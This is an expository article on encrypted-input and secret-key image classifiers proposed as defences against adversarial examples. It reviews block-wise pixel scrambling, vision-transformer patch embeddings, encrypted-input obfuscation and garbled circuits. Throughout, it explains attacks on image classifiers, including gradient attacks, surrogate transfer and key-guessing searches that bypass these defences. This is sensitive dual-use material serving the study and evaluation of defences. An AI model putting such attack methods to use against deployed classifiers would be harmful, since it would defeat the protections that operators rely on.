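# Encrypted-Input Classifiers as a Defence Against Adversarial Attacks

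## Adversarial examples, encryption and who holds the key

An encrypted-input classifier is a program that classifies inputs, such as images, that have been encrypted or scrambled with a secret key. Some researchers propose this as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker chooses so that a classifier mislabels them. They hope that an attacker without the key can neither compute such an input nor test whether one works. In this literature, "encryption" includes both image scrambling that a cryptographer would hardly call encryption and schemes with security proofs.

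### Adversarial examples

A typical adversarial example starts as a photograph that the classifier labels correctly. The attacker alters it so slightly that a person still sees the same thing, but the classifier changes its label. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces early cases to 1988 and to the spam filters of 2004. In 2013, two groups independently found an effective way to generate adversarial examples against neural networks and simpler models.

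To compare attacks, researchers fix a perturbation budget, a cap on the size of the change. A digital image usually stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range. If the numbers are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the condition on the change ρ is |ρᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every entry i. Papers write this as "ℓ∞ 8/255", because the ℓ∞ norm of ρ is its largest entry in absolute value. The cap applies to each number separately, so the attacker can change all of them by the full amount at once. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 numbers the attacker can change.

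Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019) define the attacker's task formally in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*. The attacker is given a fixed input x that the classifier F labels correctly, and must find a change ρ within the budget such that F(x + ρ) differs from F(x). Their classifier may also decline to answer, which counts as a win for the defender. Fixing x in advance matters because every classifier mislabels some ordinary inputs, and finding one of those is not an attack.

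A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unattacked inputs that it labels correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports both for 98 defended models on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 budget. The most robust of them reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The best undefended classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images. The defended models rely on adversarial training, the leading conventional method, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. The most robust model still mislabels about a quarter of the images under attack, and its clean accuracy is about six points below that of the best undefended classifier, which partly explains the interest in a different kind of defence.

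### What the attacker knows

An attacker who has the classifier's weights can find a good ρ with calculus. Let J be the loss, the number that training drives down, which is high when the classifier gives the true label y a low score. The fast gradient sign method works out how J responds to each pixel and moves every pixel by the full budget ε in the direction that raises J:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

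Stronger attacks repeat the step many times and bring the result back within the budget whenever it exceeds it. All of these are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system.

A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may have query access, the ability to submit chosen inputs and see the outputs. This is often enough to mount an attack. If the classifier returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from them. If it returns only labels, the attacker can start from a misclassified image and search along the boundary between classes for one closer to the original. In 2019, Shi and colleagues wrote that such direct attacks took 10,000 queries or more. By 2025, NIST was describing techniques that typically need fewer than 1,000.

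An attacker can also use few queries or none. The attacker trains a surrogate model, runs a white-box attack on it, and submits the result to the target. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, even those with different architectures. Transfer is a serious concern for any defence that relies only on secrecy, because the attacker does not need to see the hidden part if the surrogate behaves similarly to the target.

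The gray-box attacker falls between these extremes. In work on keyed classifiers, this attacker knows the system's design, and sometimes its weights, but not the secret key. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) give the attacker the architecture, the training and test data, and the label for any input submitted. NIST uses the term more loosely, for the whole range between black-box and white-box, so two papers that report "gray-box" robustness may have tested against quite different attackers.

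Anyone who proposes a defence has to decide what to assume the attacker knows. Cryptographers have long followed Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system's security must rest on its key alone and that everything else, including the algorithm, should be treated as public. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) traces the idea to an 1883 article on military ciphers by the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs. Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". The principle makes sense because any secret can leak, so a designer should keep few of them and make them easy to replace.

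Taran and colleagues apply the principle to classifiers. They publish the method, keep only the key secret, and want a separate key for each classifier, for example one for every self-driving car. The principle fits classifiers less well than ciphers, because a cipher's key can be changed in a moment, while a network trained on inputs scrambled under one key must be retrained for the next.

A key might make adversarial examples hard for anyone to find, even if they exist. Shi and colleagues argue for this aim, which is more modest than eliminating adversarial examples, citing work suggesting that they are inevitable when inputs have very many dimensions. In their design, a set of hidden random bits serves as the key, and the attacker knows everything about the classifier except those bits.

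### Encryption in brief

Symmetric encryption uses one secret key both to turn a message into ciphertext and to turn it back. Public-key encryption uses two keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt.

The usual standard for either kind is semantic security. It requires that an efficient observer without the key learn nothing about the message from the ciphertext that they could not have worked out anyway, for instance from knowing which messages are common. *Semantic Security and Indistinguishability in the Quantum World* (2015) explains that cryptographers mostly work with an equivalent condition because it makes proofs simpler. This condition takes the form of a game. Calderon, Johansson and Günlü (2026) describe the version for public-key encryption in *Empirical Ciphertext Distinguishability Testing of KEMs and Hybrid Encryption via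 Deep Learning*. A challenger generates the keys and shares the public one. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁. The challenger flips a coin to decide which one to encrypt and returns the ciphertext, and the attacker guesses which message was encrypted. The scheme meets the condition if every efficient attacker wins with probability at most ½ + δ, where δ is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial as the security parameter grows.

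In the symmetric version the attacker has no key to encrypt with, so the challenger encrypts messages of the attacker's choice, both before and after the challenge. If a scheme always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, the attacker can win by requesting an encryption of m₀ and comparing it with the challenge ciphertext. Semantically secure encryption therefore has to use fresh randomness every time.

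Homomorphic encryption adds the ability to compute on ciphertexts. As Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) describe it in their MIT course, *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, one party encrypts an input x, a second transforms the ciphertext, and decryption then yields f(x), where f is the function to be computed. The second party sees neither x nor f(x). Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan base the security of this method on learning with errors, the problem of recovering a secret list of numbers from many linear equations that are each slightly wrong. The best known algorithms for this problem, including quantum ones, take time exponential in the length of the list.

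### Why an ordinary classifier cannot read good ciphertext

If an operator encrypts pictures of cats and dogs with a semantically secure scheme and trains an ordinary neural network on the ciphertexts, the network provably cannot learn to output correct, readable labels without the key.

Let u be the probability that the network prints "dog" when it gets an encrypted dog, and v the probability that it prints "dog" when it gets an encrypted cat. An attacker can now play the game above with the network as a tool. The attacker draws a random cat picture as m₀ and a random dog picture as m₁, both of the same size, submits them, and runs the network on the ciphertext that comes back. If the network prints "dog" the attacker guesses m₁, and otherwise m₀. The attacker wins with probability

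½u + ½(1 − v) = ½ + (u − v)/2.

Semantic security caps this at ½ + δ, so u − v is at most 2δ. In other words, the network prints "dog" for dogs no more often, give or take a negligible amount, than it does for cats. If dogs make up a share q of the pictures, the network's accuracy is

qu + (1 − q)(1 − v) ≤ qv + (1 − q)(1 − v) + 2δ ≤ max(q, 1 − q) + 2δ.

Without the 2δ, the middle expression is a weighted average of q and 1 − q, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. The larger value is the accuracy of always guessing the more common animal without looking at the picture. If 70% of the pictures are of dogs, the ceiling is 70%. Conversely, if a network correctly classified 90% of encrypted cats and 90% of encrypted dogs, an attacker could use it to win the game 90% of the time, which would break the encryption.

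More data or a better architecture does not help, because the attacker can obtain encryptions of any pictures under the same key, assemble a labelled training set and train the network as part of the attack. The argument applies to every training method that runs in reasonable time. *A Provably Secure Strong PUF based on LWE* (2023) uses the same step for one-bit messages, where a learner that predicts the bit from the ciphertext violates semantic security.

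In what amounts to an experimental version of this, Calderon and colleagues trained networks to distinguish encryptions of an all-zero message from encryptions of random messages, using 500,000 training samples per class in most cases. On three schemes considered secure in theory, including the encryption components of two new post-quantum standards, every network's accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of 50%. On plain RSA, which is deterministic, every network scored 100%. They also tested AES, the standard symmetric cipher, with a counter that restarts every 1,000 encryptions. This mistake makes ciphertexts recur, and the larger networks scored above 99.8%. The networks thus succeeded only when the encryption leaked information. However, the scores near 50% do not prove security, because these networks saw only ciphertexts and lacked the public key that a full attacker would have.

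The best-known published form of the difficulty comes from privacy research. In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) studied schemes that disguise training data and then train an ordinary learner on it. They proved that if a disguise supports learning across a rich enough family of tasks, an attacker can tell apart the disguised versions of two inputs, even two with the same label. They also broke a prize-winning scheme called InstaHide, recovering near-identical copies of 100 private images from 5,000 disguised ones. They note an exception for a single task. An encoder that replaces each image with its correct label hides everything else and permits perfect accuracy, although this requires the encoder to do the classification itself.

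### Three ways out

The proof holds only if the ciphertexts are semantically secure, the attacker can build the classifier without the key, and the classifier's output is readable. Each of the main proposals removes a different condition.

Key-based defences give up semantic security. The operator scrambles every training and test image with a fixed secret key, for example by shuffling its pixels, and the scrambling is weak enough for patterns to survive. These patterns allow a network to learn from the images, but they are also why a cryptographer would reject the cipher. Any remaining protection must come from the attacker's difficulty in computing a useful ρ through an unknown transformation, which semantic security does not cover.

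Alternatively, someone who has the key can build the classifier and hide key-dependent secrets inside it. This requires program obfuscation, a way of publishing a program while keeping its details hidden. *Encrypted-Input Program Obfuscation* (Di Crescenzo, Bahler and McIntosh, 2020) defined a version in which the program's publisher shares a key with whoever encrypts the inputs, and *Encrypted-Input Obfuscation of Image Classifiers* (Di Crescenzo, Bahler and colleagues, 2021) applied it to images. An attacker cannot train such a program from scratch, but anyone with a copy can sort ciphertexts by label, so the security guarantee can only be that the program reveals nothing beyond its output. Functional encryption, a related technique, has the same limit. *Partially Encrypted Machine Learning using Functional Encryption* (2019) therefore tests leakage with pairs of inputs that share a public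 label and differ only in a private one.

Homomorphic encryption keeps the ciphertexts fully secure, but the network's answer is encrypted too. The attacker in the proof would run the network and get another ciphertext, which would not help them guess anything.

| Arrangement | Who encrypts | Who holds the key | Who sees the answer | Where the attacker stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-based defence | The operator, after the input arrives | The operator | The operator and the person who sent the input | Outside, sending ordinary unscrambled inputs |
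| Protected program | A trusted input source, such as a sensor | The program's publisher and the input source | Whoever runs the program | At the machine that runs the program, able to inspect its code |
| Homomorphic encryption | The client | The client | The client | At the server if the aim is to read data; at the client, with the key, if the aim is a wrong label |

The last column matters because semantic security protects a message from someone who wants to read it, but an attacker who makes an adversarial example already knows what the message contains. In a key-based defence, the attacker sends x + ρ unencrypted and the operator's own system scrambles it. A homomorphic service processes a client's adversarial image just as it would any other. Only the protected program uses the encryption key to block the attacker's access to the input, and it assumes that the attacker cannot reach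 the sensor or whatever the sensor is pointed at.

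## The case for scrambling images with a secret key

To compute an adversarial example, an attacker usually needs either the gradient of the classifier's loss or a copy of the classifier that makes similar mistakes. Supporters of key-based defences argue that a secret transformation denies the attacker both. Without the key, the attacker cannot tell how changing a pixel affects the network's input, and a copy trained under another key should make different mistakes.

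### A secret block in front of the network

Taran and colleagues blamed the failure of earlier defences on a lack of secrets. An attacker could usually find out everything the defender knew and design an attack around it. They therefore put a transformation P in front of an ordinary network E and let a secret key k fix the details of P. The classifier D scrambles the image x, runs the network on the result and picks the class j with the highest score:

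D(x) = argmaxⱼ E(P(x, k))ⱼ

P must not depend on the training data, since an attacker with the same data could then reconstruct it. The key should have at least as much randomness as the image, so that nobody can guess it. Taran and colleagues also prefer, but do not require, a P with no usable derivative, because the attacker's gradient calculation then stops at P.

Taran and colleagues assume that the classifier runs on a protected server or a special chip, so their gray-box attacker never sees the output of P. They acknowledge that an attacker who saw it could easily discover the key, or train a smooth imitation of P and run gradients through that instead. If P shuffles the pixels of a 28 × 28 image, two well-chosen images are enough to find the key, because a pair of brightness values, one from each image, can give each of the 784 pixels its own label.

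They tested about the simplest P available, a fixed random shuffle of all the pixels. They used two sets of small greyscale images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the clothes of Fashion-MNIST, and attacked the first 1,000 test images of each. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method and three versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Ordinary networks mislabelled 92% to 100% of the attacked digits, while networks trained on shuffled digits mislabelled 9% to 18%. On the clothes, the Carlini–Wagner attacks fooled the ordinary network almost every time, but the network trained on shuffled images had an error of 12% to 14%, barely above its 11.5% on clean images.

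The cruder fast gradient sign method did more damage to the keyed clothes classifier, raising its error to 27.5%. This would make sense if the attacks were only carrying over from another network, because the smallest change that fools one network is closely fitted to it. Taran and colleagues do not describe an attacker who trains a surrogate on images shuffled under a guessed key, so their results do not cover this obvious next attack. Their follow-up paper, *Machine learning through cryptographic glasses*, combines several keyed classifiers.

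### Scrambling inside blocks

Shuffling a whole image destroys the arrangement of neighbouring pixels on which image networks depend. Networks still classify shuffled digits fairly well but do poorly on shuffled colour photographs. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification*, proposed shuffling only within small blocks. They borrowed the idea from perceptual image encryption, which hides what a picture shows but leaves the file usable for other processing. Their longer follow-up, *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), added two other transformations and found that whole-image shuffling cut clean accuracy to 65.16% on CIFAR-10 and to 9.99% on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

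The block-wise method works as follows:

1. Divide the image into non-overlapping blocks of M × M pixels. With M = 4, a CIFAR-10 image yields 64 blocks.
2. Write out the red, green and blue values of each block as one list. A 4 × 4 block has 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 values.
3. Transform every list in the same way, as the key dictates.
4. Turn the lists back into blocks and return each block to its original place.
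5. Train the network on images transformed like this, and transform every test image with the same key before classifying it.

In pixel shuffling, the key generates a random ordering α of the positions in the list, and the new value at position i is p′(i) = p(α(i)). Because the list contains all three colours, a red value can end up in a blue position. Bit flipping changes values without moving them. The key selects half of the positions, and the operator replaces each value v there with 255 − v, as in a photographic negative.

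The remaining transformation uses FFX, a form of format-preserving encryption, in which the ciphertext has the same format as the message. FFX is a Feistel cipher, which splits its input into two parts and repeatedly mixes a scrambled version of one part into the other. The key again selects half of the positions. At each one, the cipher uses a password separate from the key to replace a value between 0 and 255 with a three-digit number between 0 and 999. Since only 256 inputs are possible, the operator can compute a look-up table once and reuse it for every image.

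This example applies all three transformations to a 2 × 2 block with a single colour. The shuffle is α = (2, 0, 3, 1), with positions numbered from 0, and the other two alter the top-right and bottom-left values. The FFX outputs are invented.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 190 | 60 | 50 |
| Pixel shuffling | 60 | 200 | 50 | 190 |
| Bit flipping | 200 | 65 | 195 | 50 |
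| FFX encryption | 200 | 018 | 731 | 50 |

The original block is bright at the top and dark at the bottom. None of the transformed blocks keeps that pattern, but every block in every image changes in the same way, so a network can learn what the pattern looks like after scrambling.

### The original robustness results

In their first experiments, AprilPyone and Kiya trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 images with 4 × 4 pixel shuffling. The attacker had the trained weights, the training data and the algorithm, but not the key. They call this a white-box attack, but it would usually be called gray-box because the attacker lacks the key. The attacker shuffled a test image with a guessed key, ran 40 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD, the standard repeated gradient attack) and then undid the shuffle.

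The network classified 91.55% of clean images correctly. When the attacker guessed a key and altered the images within a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell to 89.66%. Guessing a key did not help the attacker, since one version of PGD without this step lowered accuracy slightly further, to 89.17%. At 32/255, where the changes are easy to see, the guessed-key attack reduced accuracy to 61.60%.

AprilPyone and Kiya compared the 89.66% with 46% for an adversarially trained network. That comparison overstates the keyed network's advantage, because the attacker of an adversarially trained network knows everything about it. The same caution applies to comparisons with the 75.28% that Bunzel reports for the best conventional defence.

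The follow-up tested all three transformations on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give the share of attacks that succeeded at 8/255.

| Transformation (4 × 4 blocks) | Clean accuracy | PGD with the attacker's own key | PGD averaged over 30 keys | Surrogate trained under another key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.45% | 100% | – | – |
| Pixel shuffling | 91.84% | 3.30% | 1.70% | 5.07% |
| Bit flipping | 93.41% | 4.64% | 1.58% | 1.49% |
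| FFX encryption | 92.30% | 1.96% | 5.24% | 6.41% |

On ImageNet, with a 50-layer network, the FFX version reached 72.18% accuracy on clean images and 71.43% under PGD at 8/255. The undefended network reached 73.70% on clean images but failed against every PGD attack. In 2020, no other defence had come so close to an undefended network's clean accuracy on ImageNet while under attack.

AprilPyone and Kiya also ran three black-box attacks. None succeeded more than 5.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 4 × 4 blocks, or more than 6.26% on ImageNet. The journal version of their paper (2021) explains that these tests assume each user must supply the key, as an online image service might require. The attacker was therefore querying the network with a wrong key and getting answers of little use. If the provider instead stores the key and scrambles incoming images itself, as in a self-driving car, the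 attacker gets answers computed with the right key, and AprilPyone and Kiya accept that black-box attacks are then possible. The low success rates therefore do not apply to the more common arrangement, in which anyone can submit an ordinary picture and see its label.

The journal version also reports that all the attacks succeed 100% of the time when the attacker has the correct key. The adversarial examples still exist, and the key only makes them hard to find. Many similar earlier defences spoiled the attacker's gradient without removing the adversarial examples, and attackers broke them by substituting an approximate gradient. AprilPyone and Kiya argue that their method is different. The older defences altered the image only slightly, so an attacker could calculate a useful gradient as if the transformation were absent. A scrambled image is nothing like the original, so they argue that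 this approximation should fail.

### Why the number of keys settles little

A 4 × 4 colour block has 48 values, and so there are 48! ways to shuffle it. That is about 1.2 × 10⁶¹, or 2²⁰³, far more than the 2¹²⁸ keys of the most common version of AES. For bit flipping and FFX, the key only selects 24 of the 48 positions, which gives

48! / (24! · 24!) ≈ 3.2 × 10¹³ ≈ 2⁴⁵.

These figures measure the work of trying every key, which a codebreaker rarely has to do. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! keys, about 2⁸⁸, yet people solve such ciphers by hand. A partly correct guess produces partly readable text, so the solver can improve it one letter at a time. A good modern cipher prevents this by making a nearly correct key as useless as any other wrong key. Block scrambling lacks this protection, because two shuffles that differ by a single swap still agree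 on 46 of the 48 positions. An attacker does not need the exact key if a close one yields a good enough gradient.

AprilPyone and Kiya tried an attack of this kind. The attacker, who has the weights, starts from a random key and measures the network's accuracy on a batch of 128 images, then tries swapping pairs of positions in the key and keeps the swaps that improve accuracy. A 48-value key has 1,128 pairs, so the ten rounds they allowed involve at most 11,280 trials. PGD with the resulting key succeeded 77.76% of the time against bit flipping, but only 3.70% against pixel shuffling and 3.27% against FFX.

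By the paper's count, FFX has exactly as many keys as bit flipping. It may have resisted the attack because the attacker could use any password and so probably had the wrong look-up table too. Pixel shuffling withstood this search, but the search accepts only swaps that help immediately, and a better one might be more effective.

They also tested random guessing, with up to 20,000 queries per image. This was a weak test because the attacker stopped at the first key that made the network label that one image correctly. With ten classes, a useless key will do this by luck about one time in ten.

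Their results for larger blocks show most plainly that having more keys does not guarantee a stronger defence. With 4 × 4 blocks, bit flipping has 2⁴⁵ keys, and PGD with a wrong key succeeded 4.64% of the time. With 8 × 8 blocks it has about 2¹⁸⁸ keys, and the success rate was 84.34%. With 16 × 16 blocks it has about 2⁷⁶³ keys, and the success rate was 98.98%. The attacker did not need to find the key for the larger blocks, because attacks computed with a wrong key usually worked.

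### Secret patch embeddings and pre-trained models

Retraining a large network from scratch for every key is expensive, so the Tokyo researchers turned to networks that others had already trained. The vision transformer, a common design since about 2021, suits block scrambling unusually well. It cuts an image into square patches, writes each patch as a list b and multiplies the list by a learned matrix W, called the patch embedding. If the scrambling blocks coincide with the patches, a shuffle amounts to multiplying b by a permutation matrix Π, and

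(WΠᵀ)(Πb) = Wb,

because ΠᵀΠ is the identity. An operator can therefore make a network trained on ordinary pictures read shuffled ones simply by reordering the columns of W. Kiya, Iijima and colleagues (2023), in *Image and Model Transformation with Secret Key for Vision Transformer*, showed that such direct conversion is possible.

The same equation shows that the shuffle and the converted network together compute exactly the same function as the original network. Every adversarial example for the original therefore still works, even if the attacker does not know that a key exists. This also weakens the argument that scrambling is safe because a scrambled image looks nothing like its original. An attack depends on how the whole system responds to an ordinary picture, and a network can learn to cancel the scrambling. Any protection must come from the retraining, which has to give the keyed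 network weaknesses that neither the public model nor a model with another key shares.

In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) accepted that carefully designed adaptive attacks could bypass the earlier block-wise defence, a finding they credit to the developers of LINAC, a rival keyed design. (MaungMaung is the AprilPyone of the earlier papers.) They froze the main body of a public ConvMixer, a fairly small network that also reads images in patches, and trained only a new patch embedding and final layer on images shuffled in 7 × 7 blocks. Training took a single pass through the ImageNet training data.

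They repeated this with five keys to get five secret pairs of end layers. The system can pick one pair at random for each image, so the attacker has no fixed target. The attacker in their tests knows the method, the training data and the frozen body, but not the keys or the new layers.

MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in a companion paper titled *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, applied pixel shuffling to a vision transformer with 86.6 million parameters that others had already trained on about 14 million images. MaungMaung and colleagues propose giving each phone or car its own key, so that someone who takes apart one device and uses it to create adversarial examples cannot use them against the rest. This revives Taran and colleagues' idea of one key per car, and how practical it is depends on how cheaply an operator can produce each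 keyed model.

Retraining the whole network took about 15 hours on four high-end graphics processors, or 60 processor-hours per key. LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, here about 1.6% as large, took 20 hours on one such processor.

Both papers used AutoAttack on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a perturbation budget of 4/255, half the budget used in the earlier ImageNet tests. One attacker computed adversarial examples on the public model and ignored the key. The other retrained the public model under a guessed key and attacked that surrogate. The table shows the defended classifier's accuracy against each attacker.

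| Classifier | Clean images | Attack computed on the public model | Attack computed on a surrogate with a guessed key |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvMixer, undefended | 80.15% | 0.00% | – |
| ConvMixer, one secret patch embedding | 71.98% | 64.74% | 70.65% |
| Vision transformer, undefended | 85.10% | 0.0% | – |
| Fully retrained, 4 × 4 blocks | 83.40% | 78.76% | 81.45% |
| Fully retrained, 16 × 16 blocks | 82.02% | 78.69% | 79.58% |
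| LoRA, 4 × 4 blocks | 81.12% | 78.44% | 51.56% |
| LoRA, 8 × 8 blocks | 79.94% | 78.69% | 7.62% |
| LoRA, 16 × 16 blocks | 79.71% | 78.96% | 0.73% |

The fully retrained models did well. Curiously, the attacker who guessed a key did worse against them than the attacker who ignored the key. This may be because retraining on shuffled images partly rebuilds the public model's original function, as the equation above allows, so the public model remains the better surrogate.

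An attacker who guessed the wrong key still fooled the LoRA models on nearly every image, even though 16 × 16 blocks allow 768! possible shuffles, about 2⁶²⁵⁹. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA's small add-on does not fully capture the scrambling. This failure matters because LoRA training takes few enough resources to make a separate key for every device practical. Neither ImageNet study tested an attacker who queries the defended classifier and learns from its answers.

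### Where the work stands in 2026

The Tokyo group next combined several keyed transformers at random in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024). The case for this ensemble relies on the observation that adversarial examples transfer poorly between transformers with different keys.

Since then, much of the work on keyed scrambling has aimed at privacy rather than defence against attacks. *Effective Fine-Tuning of Vision Transformers with Low-Rank Adaptation for Privacy-Preserving Image Classification* (2025) uses the same shuffling of patch-sized blocks under one key, but to hide what the pictures show. *Learnable Image Encryption Without Key Management for Privacy-Preserving Vision Transformer* (Hirose, Imaizumi and Kiya, 2025) also addresses privacy. *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection for Vision Transformer-Based Models* (2026) extends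 block-wise encryption from labelling whole images to locating objects in them, and multiplies each block by a matrix. *Beyond Classification* (2026) treats pixel shuffling and intensity inversion as privacy tools and studies which tasks networks can still learn from the altered images.

In this work, "robustness" has also come to mean resistance to attacks that try to reconstruct private training images from a model, rather than attacks that cause a wrong label. Hirose, Imaizumi and Kiya use the word this way in a 2026 talk, *Enhanced Robustness against Deep Model Inversion Attacks Using Learnable Image Encryption*.

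Some defences against tampering with a network's weights also use secret keys. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) uses a key kept in secure hardware to reorder and rescale a network's internal channels, so that an attacker who knows the method cannot tell which weights to corrupt. The rearranged network computes the same function as the original, so an adversarial image that fools the original will also fool the rearranged one.

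## The case for running a protected program on encrypted inputs

The evidence for keyed scrambling comes from experiments, which cover only the attacks that someone tried. In 2020, Di Crescenzo and colleagues set out to give a proof that covers every efficient attack of a stated kind. They also assume a more dangerous attacker, who may have broken into the server and can read and run the program's code, whereas Taran and colleagues keep their classifier on a protected server. Di Crescenzo and colleagues aim to keep the program's secrets even then, "in at least some class of application scenarios".

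### Why hiding the code is not enough

An obfuscator turns a program P into an unreadable program O(P) that does the same job. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues made this precise in 2001 with three conditions:

- O(P) gives the same output as P on every input.
- O(P) is at most polynomially slower than P.
- Whatever an efficient attacker can work out from the code of O(P), an efficient simulator can work out without the code, by submitting inputs to P and reading the outputs.

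An O(P) that meets the last condition is called a "virtual black box", because reading its code is no more useful than querying it. Barak and his co-authors also proved that no obfuscator can meet this condition for every program, so researchers look for methods that work for particular kinds of program.

Password checking is the standard example of a program that can be successfully protected from people who read its code. The program must return 1 if the input x equals a secret password z, and 0 otherwise. The publisher picks a random string r and stores it with v = H(r, z), where H is a hash function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. To check x, the program computes H(r, x) and compares it with v. An intruder who reads the code finds only r and v, and can do no better than try passwords one at a time, as anyone could at the login screen.

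That is good protection as long as there are too many passwords to try. But if the secret is a single bit b, one query reveals it, no matter how well the publisher hides the code. A classifier falls between the two. Nobody can try every image, but attackers often need fewer than 1,000 queries to find an adversarial example. Someone who holds O(P) can run it as often as they like on their own machine, where no operator can count or limit the queries.

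In earlier work by the same team, an intruder cannot read the classifier's parameters but can still query the program. *Intrusion-Resilient Classifier Approximation* (Di Crescenzo, Bahler and colleagues, 2018) uses ordinary obfuscation to hide the parameters. It starts with classifiers that output yes when each of several features falls within its own range, and approximates them with wildcard patterns, for which an efficient obfuscator already existed. In four-bit numbers, the pattern 10\*\* matches exactly the values from 8 to 11, but no single pattern matches exactly 6 to 11, so some ranges have to change. On image recognition tasks, the approximate classifiers could keep more than 90% of the original's score.

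More recently, Galbraith and Russello (2023) designed a virtual black-box obfuscator for decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple tests. They point out that the leading protocols for keeping such a model private do not limit model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its answers.

### A key shared with the sensor

Encrypted-input obfuscation prevents the attacker from choosing queries. Di Crescenzo and colleagues consider a cloud program that processes encrypted readings from sensors, such as those in an electricity grid. The publisher and the sensor share the key k, but the host that runs the program does not have it.

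Encrypting the inputs is enough to protect even the one-bit secret b. The publisher and the sensor share a key k, which both use to derive the same random-looking string r. The publisher stores c = E(k, b‖r) in the program, where E is a block cipher such as AES and ‖ means "followed by". When the sensor measures a bit x, it sends d = E(k, x‖r). The host answers 1 if c = d and 0 otherwise. It learns whether x equals b, but not the value of either. It also cannot try x = 0 for itself, because computing E(k, 0‖r) requires the key.

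In general, the publisher uses k to turn P into a protected program P̂, and the sensor uses k to turn each input x into a ciphertext x̂. In the simulation style of Barak and his co-authors, the two main conditions are:

- **Correctness.** Running P̂ on x̂ gives P(x), except with negligible probability.
- **Security.** Suppose an efficient attacker has the code of P̂ and the ciphertexts of inputs x₁, …, xₙ that the attacker did not choose. Whatever the attacker can work out, an efficient simulator can work out from the answers P(x₁), …, P(xₙ) and public facts such as the program's size.

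In ordinary obfuscation, the simulator may query P on any input, so the attacker may learn anything those queries would reveal. Here the simulator gets only P's answers on the sensor's own inputs. A thief who copies P̂ but never sees a ciphertext cannot get any useful answer from it. An intruder who stays on the host sees real ciphertexts and their answers, and can rerun them, but should not be able to get an answer for any other input.

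Semantically secure encryption alone does not meet the security condition. In a common mode of AES, flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message. If P̂ accepted such ciphertexts, an intruder could alter an encrypted image without the key and watch how the answer changed. The security condition rules this out because the simulator cannot work out the answer for the altered image from the answer for the original. A construction must therefore reject altered ciphertexts or make them useless.

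### A garbled decision tree

Any program with a fixed input size can be written as a circuit of gates, such as AND and OR, that each combine two bits into one. In the mid-1980s, Andrew Yao introduced garbled circuits, a way of running a circuit without seeing the values inside it. Di Crescenzo and colleagues show that this technique can be used to build encrypted-input obfuscation that hides every gate of any circuit of polynomial size.

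A fire alarm with a two-node decision tree shows how this works. The sensor reports a smoke bit s and a temperature from 0 to 3, written as a high bit h and a low bit l. The root of the tree tests for smoke. If there is smoke, the answer is "fire". If not, the other node tests whether the temperature is 3, and answers "fire" if it is and "no fire" if it is not. As a circuit, the tree needs two gates:

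w = h AND l

answer = s OR w

The publisher garbles the circuit and the host runs it as follows:

1. For each of s, h, l and w, the publisher generates two random-looking 128-bit strings, called wire labels. One stands for 0 and the other for 1. For example, S₀ means "s is 0" and S₁ means "s is 1". The publisher derives the labels from the shared key, so the sensor can compute them too.
2. For each gate, the publisher makes a table with one row for each combination of inputs. The row contains the gate's output, encrypted so that only someone with both input labels can open it.
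3. The publisher shuffles the rows of each table and gives the tables to the host.
4. For each bit it measures, the sensor sends the matching label.
5. The host uses the labels it has to open one row in each table.

Before shuffling, the tables look like this:

| Labels that open the AND row | Contents | Labels that open the OR row | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₀ and L₀ | W₀ | S₀ and W₀ | "no fire" |
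| H₀ and L₁ | W₀ | S₀ and W₁ | "fire" |
| H₁ and L₀ | W₀ | S₁ and W₀ | "fire" |
| H₁ and L₁ | W₁ | S₁ and W₁ | "fire" |

Suppose the sensor measures no smoke and a temperature of 3. It sends S₀, H₁ and L₁. The host tries H₁ and L₁ on all four rows of the AND table. Only one row opens properly, and the host recognises it by the run of zeros that the publisher added to the contents of every row. That row contains W₁, which looks like another random string to the host. The host then uses S₀ and W₁ to open a row of the OR table and reads "fire".

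The host knows that there is a fire but not whether smoke or heat set off the alarm. It also cannot tell the AND gate from the OR gate, because each gate's table has four random-looking rows and the host can open only one of them. It can see how many gates there are and how they connect, unless the publisher disguises that too.

The host would need S₁ to find out what the program would have output if there had been smoke. The host's chance of guessing this 128-bit string is 1 in 2¹²⁸. It therefore cannot change even one bit of the input and rerun the program, as a query attack requires.

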